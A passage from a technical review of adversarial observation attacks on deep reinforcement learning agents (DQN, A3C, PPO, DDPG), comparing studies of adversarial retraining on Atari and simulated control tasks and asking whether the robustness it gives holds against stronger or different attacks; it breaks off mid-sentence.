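Behzadan and Munir trained DQNs on Pong and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The attack began when the agent's average score was at or close to its best. From then on, each observation had a fixed probability p of being perturbed with FGSM. They tried p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.004. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker knew the network's weights throughout and could change the pixels but not the score.

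They credited Kos and Song with the idea of attacking each observation with probability p. But Kos and Song's partial attacks came at fixed intervals or at moments chosen using the value estimate, and they targeted agents that had finished training. The random attack is more like the attack on every tenth frame, which had done little harm, than the one timed using the value estimate. It still disrupted a DQN that was learning.

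With p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the score fell almost steadily to a minimum and then climbed back towards its old level, in both games and with both exploration methods. Behzadan and Munir called the minimum a "phase transition point" and suggested that recovery starts once the replay buffer holds enough perturbed frames. With p = 0.8 and p = 1.0, the agents had not recovered when the experiments ended, though longer training might have changed that. Behzadan and Munir tested no probability between 0.4 and 0.8, so a sharp threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere in that range. Behzadan and Hsu later repeated the experiment with a DQN on CartPole at the same four probabilities and again saw recovery only at 0.2 and 0.4.

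Unlike the DQNs at p = 1.0, Kos and Song's A3C agent recovered when every frame was perturbed, even though its perturbation budget of 0.005 was slightly larger. Several differences might explain this. A3C has no replay buffer, so it doesn't train on old clean frames alongside new perturbed ones. Its input was also much smaller, and in a linear network with weights of similar size, the same budget would shift the output only a sixteenth as far. Finally, A3C samples its actions, which may have weakened the attack, as it may have for the A3C policies that Huang and colleagues tested. Neither study ran both algorithms under the same attack, so the cause is unknown.

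After training, Behzadan and Munir tested the policies without an attacker. The agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 played almost as well as the original policy, but those trained at p = 0.8 and 1.0 played far worse. An agent trained at p = 1.0 had seen no clean frames since the attack began, so they may have become unfamiliar to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had also played badly on the perturbed frames it was used to.

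In the final test, the attacker perturbed every frame, again with FGSM and a budget of 0.004. Policies trained under attack scored higher than policies trained without one, and Behzadan and Munir concluded that they were more robust. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, put the improvement on Pong at −21 to −5. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's and runs from −21 to +21, so an agent at −5 wins many more points than one at −21 but still loses the game. The agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 were resilient, because they climbed back towards their best scores while part of their input was under attack, but they were only partly robust, because they could not win when the attacker perturbed every frame.

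Later summaries, including one by the original researchers, often left out this difference. In the 2017 paper, "almost as well" describes how recovered agents played when nobody attacked them. *The Faults in Our π∗s*, a survey by Behzadan and Munir (2018), says that recovered agents performed almost as well as unperturbed agents "under test-time attacks". Readers could easily take this to mean that retraining had nearly solved the problem.

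Adaptation worked at the two lower probabilities and failed at the two higher ones, but other summaries mention only one half of these results. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that adversarial training gives a DQN normal performance at p = 0.2 and 0.4, and treats this as a successful defence. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Behzadan and Munir had found it challenging for the agent to adapt to attacks during training.

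### Random moves or noisy weights

Behzadan and Munir ran every experiment with two kinds of exploration. The first was the standard DQN method of occasional random moves. The second was NoisyNet, which Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, had introduced a few months earlier. NoisyNet adds noise to the network's weights instead of to the agent's choice of action. In place of a single number, each noisy weight has the form

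w = μ + σ · ξ

where ξ is a random number with mean zero that the program keeps redrawing. Training adjusts both μ and σ, so the network learns how much noise to apply to each weight. In the DQN version, the noise is in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The agent makes no deliberately random moves and always takes the action with the highest value under the current noise.

At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the scores of agents with ordinary random exploration fell less before recovering. The NoisyNet agents' scores fell further but reached their lowest point and recovered in fewer iterations. Behzadan and Munir interpret this as better robustness for ordinary exploration, meaning that scores held up better during training, and possibly better resilience for NoisyNet. When they froze the policies and attacked every frame, the agents trained with ordinary exploration did better in all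 cases.

Behzadan and Munir offered an explanation for that last result. Agents with ordinary exploration took longer to reach the turning point, so they met more perturbed frames and may have learned to handle a wider variety of them. If so, quick recovery would leave an agent less robust, and a trainer who stopped as soon as the score was back might end up with a weaker agent. They left this for later work to check. One test would be to train both kinds of agent on the same number of perturbed frames after recovery and then attack the frozen policies.

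Behzadan and Munir's next study, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), suggests the opposite. They proposed adding noise to the weights as a defence and compared the two methods on three Atari games, which their survey lists as Enduro, Assault and "Blackout", presumably Breakout. NoisyNet agents were more resistant to FGSM at test time and much more resistant to attacks during training.

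The studies differ enough that both results could be right. The 2018 study attacked training with the black-box method from Behzadan and Munir's January 2017 paper, in which the attacker works on a copy of the agent and tries to steer the real agent towards a policy the attacker has chosen. Perturbations may transfer less well to a network whose weights keep changing at random, which was part of the explanation given in the 2018 study. The attacker in the December 2017 study could read the weights, so it didn't need perturbations to transfer. That difference does not explain the test-time results, where NoisyNet also did better against FGSM in the white-box setting. Ordinary variation between training runs could also have reversed the ranking, so these experiments don't give much reason to prefer either method.

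### Missing repeats and a single attack

Neither Kos and Song nor Behzadan and Munir report how many agents they trained for each setting or how many random seeds they used. Kos and Song mention a lack of space in their short workshop paper. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, reported how many policies they trained and how they chose among them. Behzadan and Munir's training curves average the latest 100 episodes, which smooths out random variation within a run but does not show whether a second run would give similar results. Others could check this, since Behzadan and Munir published the code in *rlattack dev*, with example commands for attacks during training and at test time.

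Repeated runs matter a great deal for this kind of training because results can vary widely between them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that one method of adversarially training DQNs on Pong, run three times, produced one agent that scored −21 under an attack and two that scored +21 under the same attack. Anyone who had run it only once would have concluded that the method either fails completely or works perfectly. The 2022 training methods were different, so the spread in 2017 may have been smaller, but a shift from −21 to −5 is well within a range of 42 points. The recovery results are better supported, because the split between low and high probabilities appeared in two games, with two exploration methods, and again on CartPole.

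Both studies present their main results as curves and give almost no scores in the text. Readers have to estimate the gap between curves by eye and cannot tell how far it exceeds the variation between test games. This is why the best-known number for Behzadan and Munir's gain on Pong comes from Zhang and colleagues, not the original paper.

The games were also simple. Zhang and colleagues call Pong one of the simplest Atari environments. In Breakout, as in Pong, the player moves a paddle to meet a ball, and the right move usually depends on a few objects. An agent may relearn such a game from slightly distorted frames more easily than one with many enemies on the screen, such as Chopper Command or Space Invaders, but neither retraining study tested this.

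The main limitation of the robustness results is the choice of attack. Behzadan and Munir tested their agents with the same one-step method and budget as in training. Kos and Song varied the budget but tested retrained agents only with FGSM. They warned that these agents might still be vulnerable to other methods, such as attacks that use optimization to find a perturbation, though they thought such attacks too slow to be practical while an agent is playing. In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu wrote that adversarial training protects a model against the type of attack used in training but leaves it vulnerable to others. Later tests with multi-step attacks confirmed this for many retrained agents.

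## Retraining control policies, and which kind of robustness it gave

Two groups published similar experiments on simulated control tasks in 2017. In these tasks the agent reads a few positions and velocities instead of a screen, and its actions push a cart or turn a joint. Both groups called their policies robust, but they mostly measured robustness to changed physics, such as a heavier body or a longer pole, which is separate from robustness to false observations.

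Mandlekar and colleagues wrote the control problem in a form that keeps the two apart:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; μ) + ν

oₜ = g(sₜ) + ω

The function f describes the physics that turns the current state and action into the next state, and μ stands for parameters such as mass and friction. The term ν is a disturbance that physically moves the system, such as a gust of wind. The agent sees only oₜ, and ω is the error in what it sees. In an observation attack, the attacker chooses ω but doesn't change μ or ν. When μ changes, the agent's observations are still correct, but its actions no longer have their usual effects.

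An invented example shows how a policy can be robust to changed physics but not to false observations, or the reverse. A controller has to keep a quantity x at zero. In each step the physics multiplies x by a, which is normally 1, and the controller subtracts k times its reading of x. A gentle controller has k = 0.5 and a forceful one has k = 1.5. With correct readings, both halve the distance from zero at every step, though the forceful one overshoots to the other side. If the physics changes so that a = 2, the forceful controller still halves the distance, but under the gentle one the distance grows by half at every step. If a stays at 1 but an attacker can falsify each reading by up to ε, the attacker can keep x up to ε from zero in the long run under the gentle controller, and up to 3ε under the forceful one.

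Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020. They called the problem in which an agent receives false observations a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). They wrote that changes in mass or length fit better into the older robust Markov decision process, where the agent sees the true state and the environment follows the worst of several possible transition rules.

### An attack that aims at the worst action

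Pattanaik and colleagues first defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more likely, meaning the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Huang and colleagues had used FGSM to make the agent's preferred action less likely. Pattanaik and colleagues changed the goal because some wrong actions in a game or control task barely reduce the agent's reward, whereas any wrong label in image classification counts as a successful attack.

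Let π be the softmax of the Q-values, a* the best action in the true state s, and a_w the worst. The two attacks look for an attacked observation s̃ as follows:

- Older attack: make −log π(a* | s̃) as large as possible
- Worst-action attack: make −log π(a_w | s̃) as small as possible

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, with values 2.0, 1.9 and 0. A and B are nearly equally good, and C is disastrous. The attacker can move a single input x up or down by 0.1. The network's value for A does not depend on x, its value for B rises by 5 per unit of x, and its value for C falls by 25 per unit.

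| | A | B | C | Action taken | True value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 | A | 2.0 |
| x raised by 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −2.5 | B | 1.9 |
| x lowered by 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | C | 0 |

The softmax probabilities before the attack are about 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. The gradient of the older loss is 0.444 × 5 − 0.066 × 25, or about 0.6, so the older attack raises x. The agent switches to B and loses almost nothing. The worst-action attack lowers x, and the agent chooses C. *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), written for a later version of the work, argues more generally that the older loss depends only on the probability of the best action, not on how the remaining probability is spread over the others.

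The worst-action attack is optimal, as the same paper claims, only if the attacker can push the agent into the worst action. If C's value fell by 10 per unit instead of 25, lowering x would raise C's value only to 1.0, and the agent would still choose A, whereas the older attack would move it to B. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* provides some evidence of this weakness. It compared multi-step versions of both attacks on PPO agents in three Atari games. The worst-action attack did more damage to ordinary agents in every game, but the older attack was often stronger against agents trained under attack. In Space Invaders, the worst-action attack cut an ordinary agent's score to 68 points and the older attack cut it to 133, but one kind of adversarially trained agent scored 2,215 under the worst-action attack and 1,995 under the older one.

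Pattanaik and colleagues changed both the loss and the way the attack searches for a perturbation. Their attack computes the gradient once, scales it to a fixed length, and tries many random step sizes along that line. For each candidate, it finds the action the agent would take and that action's value in the true state, then keeps the candidate with the lowest value. They also tried a version that replaces the gradient with many samples of random noise and selects among them in the same way.

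They attacked double DQN agents on CartPole and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used both versions of their attack and the attack of Huang and colleagues. The gradient version did the most damage. Random noise with the check came second, ahead of both the older attack and gradient descent without the check. This order suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from testing many candidates against the Q-function, and less of it from the new loss than the theory implies.

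### A gradient error for continuous actions

DDPG agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the torque on a joint, so an attacker cannot list the actions and pick the worst. Pattanaik and colleagues used DDPG's own Q-function instead. With U for the policy, the goal is an observation s̃ whose action U(s̃) has a low value in the true state s, so the attacker should minimize Q(s, U(s̃)). The true state stays fixed in the first position, and the gradient has one term:

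(∂Q/∂U) · (∂U/∂s̃)

Their formula has a second term, ∂Q/∂s, which serves a different goal, that of minimizing Q(s̃, U(s̃)), the value of the situation that the false observation depicts. An observation may show a robot about to fall over, but the action that suits that robot may do no harm to one that is standing upright.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out this "glitch" in 2020 and found the corrected attack more successful. The mistake could be serious near the true state. DDPG trains U to choose the action that Q rates highest, and ∂Q/∂U is zero at such a maximum, so the better the policy fits its Q-function, the more the attack's first step follows the wrong term. Scoring each candidate action in the true state limited the harm, because the attack still chose correctly among the candidates it found. But it
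searched for them in a poor direction, so the DDPG agents probably trained against a weaker attack than intended.

### Retrained on false observations, tested on changed physics

Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents normally, then retrained them under the gradient attack for the same number of steps. They used double DQN for CartPole (50,000 steps) and Mountain Car (40,000), and DDPG for two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper (1 million) and the two-legged Half-Cheetah (2 million). The attack's size was 0.03 on Hopper and 0.05 on Half-Cheetah, with all states scaled from 0 to 1. This size limits the total length of the change, whereas FGSM limits the change to each value. They report that the ordinary agents in the comparison had trained for the same number of steps as the retrained ones, which rules out extra training as the explanation for any difference between them.

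They then varied physical parameters, such as the cart's mass and the pole's length, over a grid of settings. For each setting, they averaged the return over 100 episodes with four random seeds. They show the results as coloured maps and give no numbers in the text. The retrained agents did better over a wide range of settings in all four tasks. On Mountain Car, the gain was largest where the engine was only just strong enough for the hill. Neither agent got out of the valley with a weaker engine, and both got out easily with a stronger one.

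Pattanaik and colleagues did not attack the observations of the retrained agents, so their experiments cannot show whether retraining protected an agent against the attack it had trained on, and they do not claim that it did. In the short version they published in 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, they claim robustness to "parameter variations" and report retraining results only for Mountain Car and Hopper.

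Pattanaik and colleagues likened training on an agent's worst trajectories to methods that maximize the average return over the worst few percent of cases, but left the theoretical connection to future work. A plausible reason that false observations prepare an agent for a heavier cart is that a fooled agent often gets into awkward positions, such as a steeply leaning pole, and learns how to recover from them. Changed physics would bring it into similar positions. If the program stored true states, as seems likely from the paper's pseudocode, the agent would learn correct values for those positions. This could help with a longer pole and still leave the agent vulnerable to false readings.

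The retrained agents also scored higher under the original physics, so part of their gain across the grid may come from a better policy overall rather than from greater robustness. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to compare retrained agents with ordinary agents that score equally well under the original physics.

### Perturbed physics and a gradual schedule

At the same time, Mandlekar and colleagues used TRPO on four simulated tasks: Inverted Pendulum, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker. Their perturbation follows the gradient of the squared length of the policy's average action. This pushes the agent towards larger actions, which can make a system unstable. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that this loss is only a heuristic, because a large action isn't necessarily a bad one.

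Zhang and colleagues later described this attack as based on FGSM, but Mandlekar and colleagues deliberately used the full gradient, multiplied by ε, instead of only its sign. Using the sign changes every input by the same amount, which makes sense for pixels because they all measure the same thing. A robot's state mixes angles with velocities, so the same step may be tiny for one and enormous for another.

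Mandlekar and colleagues could apply the perturbation in three places, corresponding to μ, ν and ω in the equations above. For μ, they first drew the physical parameters at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then added the gradient step. For ν, they moved the robot. They say on their project page that they investigated all three, but the paper omits the results for ω for lack of space. The published results therefore include no test of a retrained agent under an observation attack, and neither do those of Pattanaik and colleagues.

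Training ran for 2,000 iterations, starting with almost no perturbations. Every 200 iterations, the probability of a perturbation at each time step increased, until it reached 0.1 for disturbances of the state and 0.5 for changes in the physics. Mandlekar and colleagues found this gradual schedule necessary for the policies to converge. Behzadan and Munir's DQNs faced perturbations at full frequency from the moment the attack began, and failed to recover at frequencies of 0.8 and above. A gradual start might have helped them, but the comparison is only weak evidence for this because the algorithms and perturbations also differ.

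The main results, mostly curves and maps, compare ordinary agents with agents trained on random or adversarial perturbations. On Inverted Pendulum, disturbances of the state badly hurt the ordinary agent. The adversarially trained agent did best when disturbances were about as frequent as in training, but the randomly trained agent did better when they were more frequent. Against random disturbances, the adversarially trained agent held its score at every frequency, unlike the randomly trained one. With changed physics, both kinds of training helped a great deal on Inverted Pendulum and Walker. The adversarially trained agents tended to score somewhat higher on the maps of mass and friction, but the researchers were unsure whether using the gradient helped substantially there.

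They also tested an explanation from control theory, where a result for simple linear systems suggests that a controller is more vulnerable to small changes in the system if it needs strong actions to keep the system stable. By this reasoning, robust agents should act more gently. In Inverted Pendulum, the average squared size of the actions fell from 1.413 for the ordinary agent to 0.015 for the adversarially trained one, and in Walker it fell from 15.2 to 8.7. But it rose slightly in Half-Cheetah and more than doubled in Hopper, from 2.2 to 4.6. Gentle control is evidently not the whole explanation, and in the invented example above, the forceful controller survived the change in physics.

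The way agents were selected makes all these results harder to trust. For each kind of training, Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 agents and kept the one with the best learning curve, because training often produced poor agents too. Pattanaik and colleagues criticized the high variance and the use of the best agents instead of averages for comparison. The same rule applied to all three kinds of agent, but it still favours the method whose scores vary most. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 15 agents lies on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Two methods with the same mean score and standard deviations of 100 and 300 would then appear to differ by almost 350 points. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledged the variance as a problem to work on.

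### PPO and DDPG under observation attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test in 2020. They trained PPO and DDPG agents with half or all of the training steps under attack, then attacked the finished policies' observations in five ways. The first was the corrected version of Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, and the second was random noise. The third, the maximal action difference attack, searches for the observation that changes the agent's action the most. The fourth, the robust Sarsa attack, trains a new Q-function for the frozen policy and uses it to find damaging actions, so it does not depend on the Q-function left over from training. The fifth combines the third and fourth.

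Each cell in the PPO table gives the average score without an attack and then the lowest average under any of the five attacks, over 50 episodes.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The agents trained under attack hardly learned to move. On Hopper, the ordinary agent scored higher under the strongest attack than the agent attacked during half of its training did without any attack.

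PPO learns a state-value function V(s) instead of a Q-function. V(s) estimates the return from a state but not the value of individual actions, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the training attack look for the observation with the lowest V. This resembles the gradient error described above, because it finds an observation of a bad situation rather than one that provokes a bad action. They acknowledged that the attack usually works poorly on PPO. The ordinary Walker2d agent still scored 4,589 points under it, and the ordinary Humanoid agent scored slightly more than it did without the attack. However, agents trained under the attack performed very badly, even though it had little effect on these finished agents.

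These figures are strong evidence that the recipe can fail, but weaker evidence that it must. An agent attacked at every training step had no initial clean phase, unlike the agents that Pattanaik and colleagues retrained. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training of ordinary PPO at least 15 times but mention no repeats for PPO trained under attack. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* got much better results with PPO on Atari games. One of its methods, modelled on Kos and Song, trained on clean frames for the first third of 100 million steps and then on attacked frames. Another followed Mandlekar and colleagues' gradual schedule. The tests used seven-step PGD with changes of up to 4 of the 256 brightness levels, and the results were averaged over five agents per method. In Boxing, ordinary PPO fell from 99 points to between −9 and 11, depending on the attack, while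 the first method kept about 98 points and the second between 83 and 94. In Space Invaders, the most damaging attack lowered the first method's clean score by 18% and the second's by 17%, but both kept more than 1,970 points under every attack, where ordinary PPO kept at most 133. That study attacked the policy's action probabilities instead of V, and its agents chose from a short list of actions. Either difference could explain why training succeeded.

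DDPG does learn a Q-function, so Zhang and colleagues could train it under the corrected attack. Each cell in the next table again gives the clean score and the lowest score under attack, both for the agent with the median result among 11 training runs. The clean scores come from the paper's appendix, because its main table repeats the ordinary agents' clean scores in the row for half-attacked training, apparently by mistake.

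| Task | Ordinary DDPG | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 1,522 / 31 | 1,082 / −52 |
| Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 2,694 / 41 | 973 / 24 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 39 | 1,000 / 82 |
| Reacher | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −25.8 | −5.7 / −27.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 1,818 / 837 | 462 / 302 |

When half the training steps were attacked, DDPG kept its clean score on Ant, Inverted Pendulum and Walker2d, lost a little on Reacher (in which a robot arm reaches for a target), and lost about a fifth on Hopper. When every step was attacked, it lost roughly three quarters of its clean score on Hopper and Walker2d. DDPG tolerated attacks during training far better than PPO did, but gained almost no robustness from them. Under the strongest attack, the agents trained with half their steps attacked did worse than ordinary ones in three of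 the five tasks. Their small advantage on Walker2d means little, because scores on that task varied by more than 700 points between episodes.

The full results give little support for the explanation that the agents had learned to resist the training attack and then met stronger ones. Against the corrected Q-function attack, the kind they had trained on, the half-attacked agents scored 1,789 on Hopper, where ordinary DDPG scored 2,504. On Inverted Pendulum they scored 703, while the ordinary agent's score did not drop. They scored slightly higher than ordinary DDPG in the other three tasks. The comparison is not quite even, because this attack relies on each agent's own Q-function, and a poor Q-function makes an agent look safer than it is. The ordinary agent looked safe in this way on Inverted Pendulum, but the robust Sarsa attack cut its score from 1,000 to 92.

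On Hopper, DDPG agents trained on false observations became better at handling changed physics in one study and worse at handling false observations in another. These results are compatible because they concern different properties, but the studies also used different implementations and attack budgets. Neither group tested the same retrained agent for both kinds of robustness.

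## Whether the gain survives stronger attacks

The 2017 Atari studies tested their retrained agents only with FGSM, the attack most of those agents had trained on. A real attacker could use a larger perturbation budget or a better method of searching for perturbations. Later researchers tested DQNs against such attacks and found that much of the protection disappeared, though how much depended on the game and the training.

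### Four kinds of transfer

Protection transfers if it still works under conditions that differ from those in training. Four kinds of transfer matter for these agents:

- Other budgets: an agent trained at one value of ε keeps its score when the attacker uses another, usually a larger one.
- Other attack methods: the agent keeps its score when the attacker uses a different loss, takes more steps or searches in another way.
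- Other games: the recipe also works on games other than the one where it first succeeded. A network trained on Pong can't play Freeway, so each game needs a new agent.
- Clean play: the agent keeps its score when the attack stops.

The early studies of retraining under observation attacks covered few of these:

| Study | Other budgets | Other attack methods | Other games | Clean play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
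| Kos and Song (A3C) | Yes | Trained on noise, tested with FGSM | Pong only | No scores reported |
| Behzadan and Munir (DQN) | No | No | Pong and Breakout | Yes |
| Behzadan and Hsu (DQN) | No | No | CartPole only | No |

The two control studies from 2017 report no results from attacking a retrained agent's observations, so they provide no evidence about other budgets or attack methods. Two groups ran the missing test for DQNs, a multi-step attack, in 2019 and 2020.

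### An adversarially trained DQN under ten-step PGD

Zhang and colleagues followed Behzadan and Munir in attacking half of the frames while training DQNs on four Atari games. They then attacked the trained agents with ten-step PGD, using the preferred-action loss and a budget of 1/255, or one brightness step. The table gives averages over 50 episodes.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, clean | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Retrained DQN, clean | Retrained DQN, attacked |
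|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56.4 | 1,126 | 9.4 |

On RoadRunner, the fourth game, the DQN trained under attack scored 22,944 on clean frames and 14 under PGD.

Training under attack therefore lowered the clean score in all three games in the table and brought no visible protection. Protection may have been hard to see partly because scores can't fall below −21 in Pong or 0 in Freeway, so an agent could have become somewhat harder to fool and still have received the lowest possible score. BankHeist leaves more room to see a difference, and there the agent trained under attack did worse than the ordinary one.

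Zhang and colleagues didn't test these agents with FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, so the agents may have learned to resist FGSM but not PGD, or they may have learned to resist neither. The group's DDPG agents, which were attacked during half their training steps, had shown little resistance even to the kind of attack used in training. The researchers also don't describe any repeated runs for DQN, where training one ordinary agent took about 15 hours on a graphics card.

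### Training frames that reinforce the agent's choice

Fischer and colleagues had obtained better results a year earlier, from an experiment designed to sabotage training. They reversed the sign in FGSM:

x′ = x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here y is the action the network ranks highest, so the perturbation makes the network more confident in that action. They expected the agent to appear to learn well and then play badly once the perturbations stopped. They trained one DQN on such frames with ε = 0.004 and another on clean frames. Both agents had several standard improvements, including double DQN, and trained for 4 million frames.

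At test time, the researchers switched the perturbation back to its usual sign and attacked with 1, 4 or 50 steps. Each cell gives the average over 15 games, first for the ordinary DQN and then for the DQN trained on reinforcing perturbations.

| Game | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 / 21.7 | 0.0 / 23.1 | 0.0 / 22.5 | 0.0 / 21.2 |
| Pong | 20.2 / 20.5 | −21.0 / −5.8 | −20.7 / −12.9 | −21.0 / −13.7 |
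| Boxing | 95.9 / 84.8 | 7.4 / 10.6 | −2.8 / 9.2 | 3.8 / 8.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222 / 220 | 17 / 139 | 3 / 45 | 3 / 42 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 / 7,067 | 0 / 1,313 | 0 / 1,267 | 0 / 1,247 |

Retraining on perturbed observations did little harm to clean play except on Freeway, and perhaps on Road Runner and Boxing. It also made the agent more robust in most games. On Freeway, the retrained agent scored 21.2 under the 50-step attack, almost the same as on clean frames, while the ordinary DQN scored zero. On Pong, it did better than the ordinary DQN but still lost clearly, and on Boxing the gain was small.

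These results show that training a plain DQN on perturbed frames can sometimes protect it against a multi-step attack. But the Freeway result may be less impressive than it looks. In Freeway, the player scores by moving a chicken up the screen across a busy road, and a car that hits the chicken only pushes it back. An agent that always moved up would score many points without looking at the screen, so no attack on its observations could affect it. Fischer and colleagues' agent scored nearly the same in all four tests, which fits such a policy, but they don't report which actions it took, so this is a guess.

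Bank Heist and Road Runner scores are hard to interpret for another reason. The agents usually learned only the first level, so they alternated between a good score and almost nothing, and the standard deviation was often as large as the average. The Pong scores varied much less, by 4 to 5 points between games for the agent trained on perturbed frames. With 15 games per test, that agent's fall from −5.8 to −12.9 is too large to be explained by chance variation between games, though a second training run might have produced a different agent.

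### Why the Pong results differ

Zhang and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with raising the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, but when Zhang's group trained its own DQN on the same idea, the score under attack stayed at −21. The perturbation budgets were almost identical, at 0.004 and 1/255 (about 0.0039), but the attacks, training schedules and implementations all differed.

The number of attack steps probably accounts for part of the gap. Under a one-step attack, Behzadan and Munir's agent scored −5 and Fischer and colleagues' agent scored −5.8. Increasing the attack to 50 steps lowered the score of Fischer and colleagues' agent by about 8 points. A similar drop would take Behzadan and Munir's agent to about −13, halfway from −5 to −21. This is only a rough guide, because Fischer and colleagues trained on reinforcing perturbations and Behzadan and Munir trained on harmful ones.

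The training schedule could account for more of the difference. Behzadan and Munir started the attack when the agent was already playing at or near its best. Zhang and colleagues don't say when the attack started in their baseline, or how its strength changed over the 6 million frames of training. They trained their own defence without any robustness penalty for 1.5 million steps, then increased the perturbation budget gradually over 4 million. If the baseline faced the full attack from the first frame, it had a harder task than either their defended agent or Behzadan and Munir's 2017 agent.

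The share of attacked frames matters too. Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered when 40% of frames were attacked but not when 80% were. The later baseline used 50%, and its clean Pong score of 10.1 falls between the near-normal play of the agents that recovered and the very poor play of those that did not.

The networks and training programs also differed. Behzadan and Munir followed the original DQN design, with four stacked frames as input. Zhang and colleagues used a single frame and trained with double DQN and prioritized replay, which draws transitions with large prediction errors more often. If attacked frames produced larger errors, they would have made up more than half of what the network learned from, but the researchers didn't measure this. The single frame, by contrast, should have made attacks harder, because it gives the attacker a quarter as many pixels to change. None of these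 studies varied these factors one at a time, which could have separated their effects.

### Later fine-tuning and larger budgets

Fine-tuning a trained DQN on multi-step perturbations gives a more encouraging result. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker is a second DQN that learns which frames are worth perturbing. The researchers trained this attacker against an ordinary agent using PGD, then froze the attacker and continued training the agent against it. They tested the retrained agent with PGD, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to look for the smallest change that alters the network's output.

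| Game | Original agent, clean | Fine-tuned agent, clean | PGD | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Fishing Derby | 30.6 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
| Boxing | 69.6 | 74.7 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,178 | 1,400 | 1,080 | 980 | 950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 805 | 1,020 | 660 | 587 | 464 |

Fine-tuning on PGD attacks only partly protected the agents against other methods. They did best against PGD. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, did more damage in all five games. Carlini–Wagner had been the least successful of the three against the original agents, on a measure that combines damage with how rarely the attacker acts, but it gave the fine-tuned agents their lowest score in four of the five games.

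These high scores don't contradict the −21 in Zhang and colleagues' test, because the attacker here perturbed only selected frames. It had also learned to select them by playing against the original agent, and it is unclear from the study whether the attacker was retrained after the agent changed. The table omits the original agents' scores under the same attacks, so the size of the gain is unknown. The 2% to 27% improvement on clean frames could come from longer training alone, since no control agent was trained for the same extra time on clean frames.

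With PPO, protection transferred better between attack losses. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested its versions of the early recipes against attacks using the best-action loss, the worst-action loss and a third loss that makes the attacked policy differ from the clean one. On the shooting game Carnival, the version modelled on Kos and Song scored 3,918 on clean frames and at least 3,743 under every attack. The version with gradually more frequent attacks scored 3,781 on clean frames and at least 3,567 under attack. But all three attacks used the same seven-step search, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that search differently.

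The clearest test of whether robustness carries over to larger attack budgets used agents with a different defence. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked DQNs that Zhang and colleagues had trained with a consistency penalty at ε = 1/255. They used larger budgets, with FGSM and four attacks that add a fixed pattern to many frames. The Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 under all five attacks at ε = 0.01, but at 0.02 it fell to −14.6 under FGSM and below −20 under the others. The Freeway agent, which usually scores 30, still scored at least 29.4 at 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05.

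Protection can therefore hold at two and a half times the training budget and collapse at five times. Kos and Song's A3C agent withstood a fivefold increase, but only from 0.001 to 0.005, so the largest perturbation was still about one brightness step. Tekgul and colleagues report that training at a larger budget, the obvious remedy, made the penalty-trained agents perform poorly.

### Overfitting to the training attack

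Research on image classifiers suggests three reasons why protection against one attack may fail against another. The network may learn the pattern of the first attack, develop gradients that mislead that attack, or use the perturbation as a clue to the right answer. None of these explanations has been properly tested on retrained DQNs.

Behzadan and Hsu explained retraining by analogy with classifiers, saying that a network that has learned one attack's pattern can ignore or correct perturbations of that type and still be sensitive to others. The *Deep-Attack* results fit this explanation, since the agents resisted PGD best and a formerly weak attack became the most damaging. But it can't account for all of the protection, because Kos and Song's agents gained some against FGSM from random noise, which has no such pattern, and Fischer and colleagues' agent gained some from perturbations that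 pointed the opposite way from those in the test.

Misleading gradients are a more serious problem, because they can make a network look robust when it isn't. Suppose the preferred action leads by a margin that depends on the change d in one input value, with a budget of 0.02:

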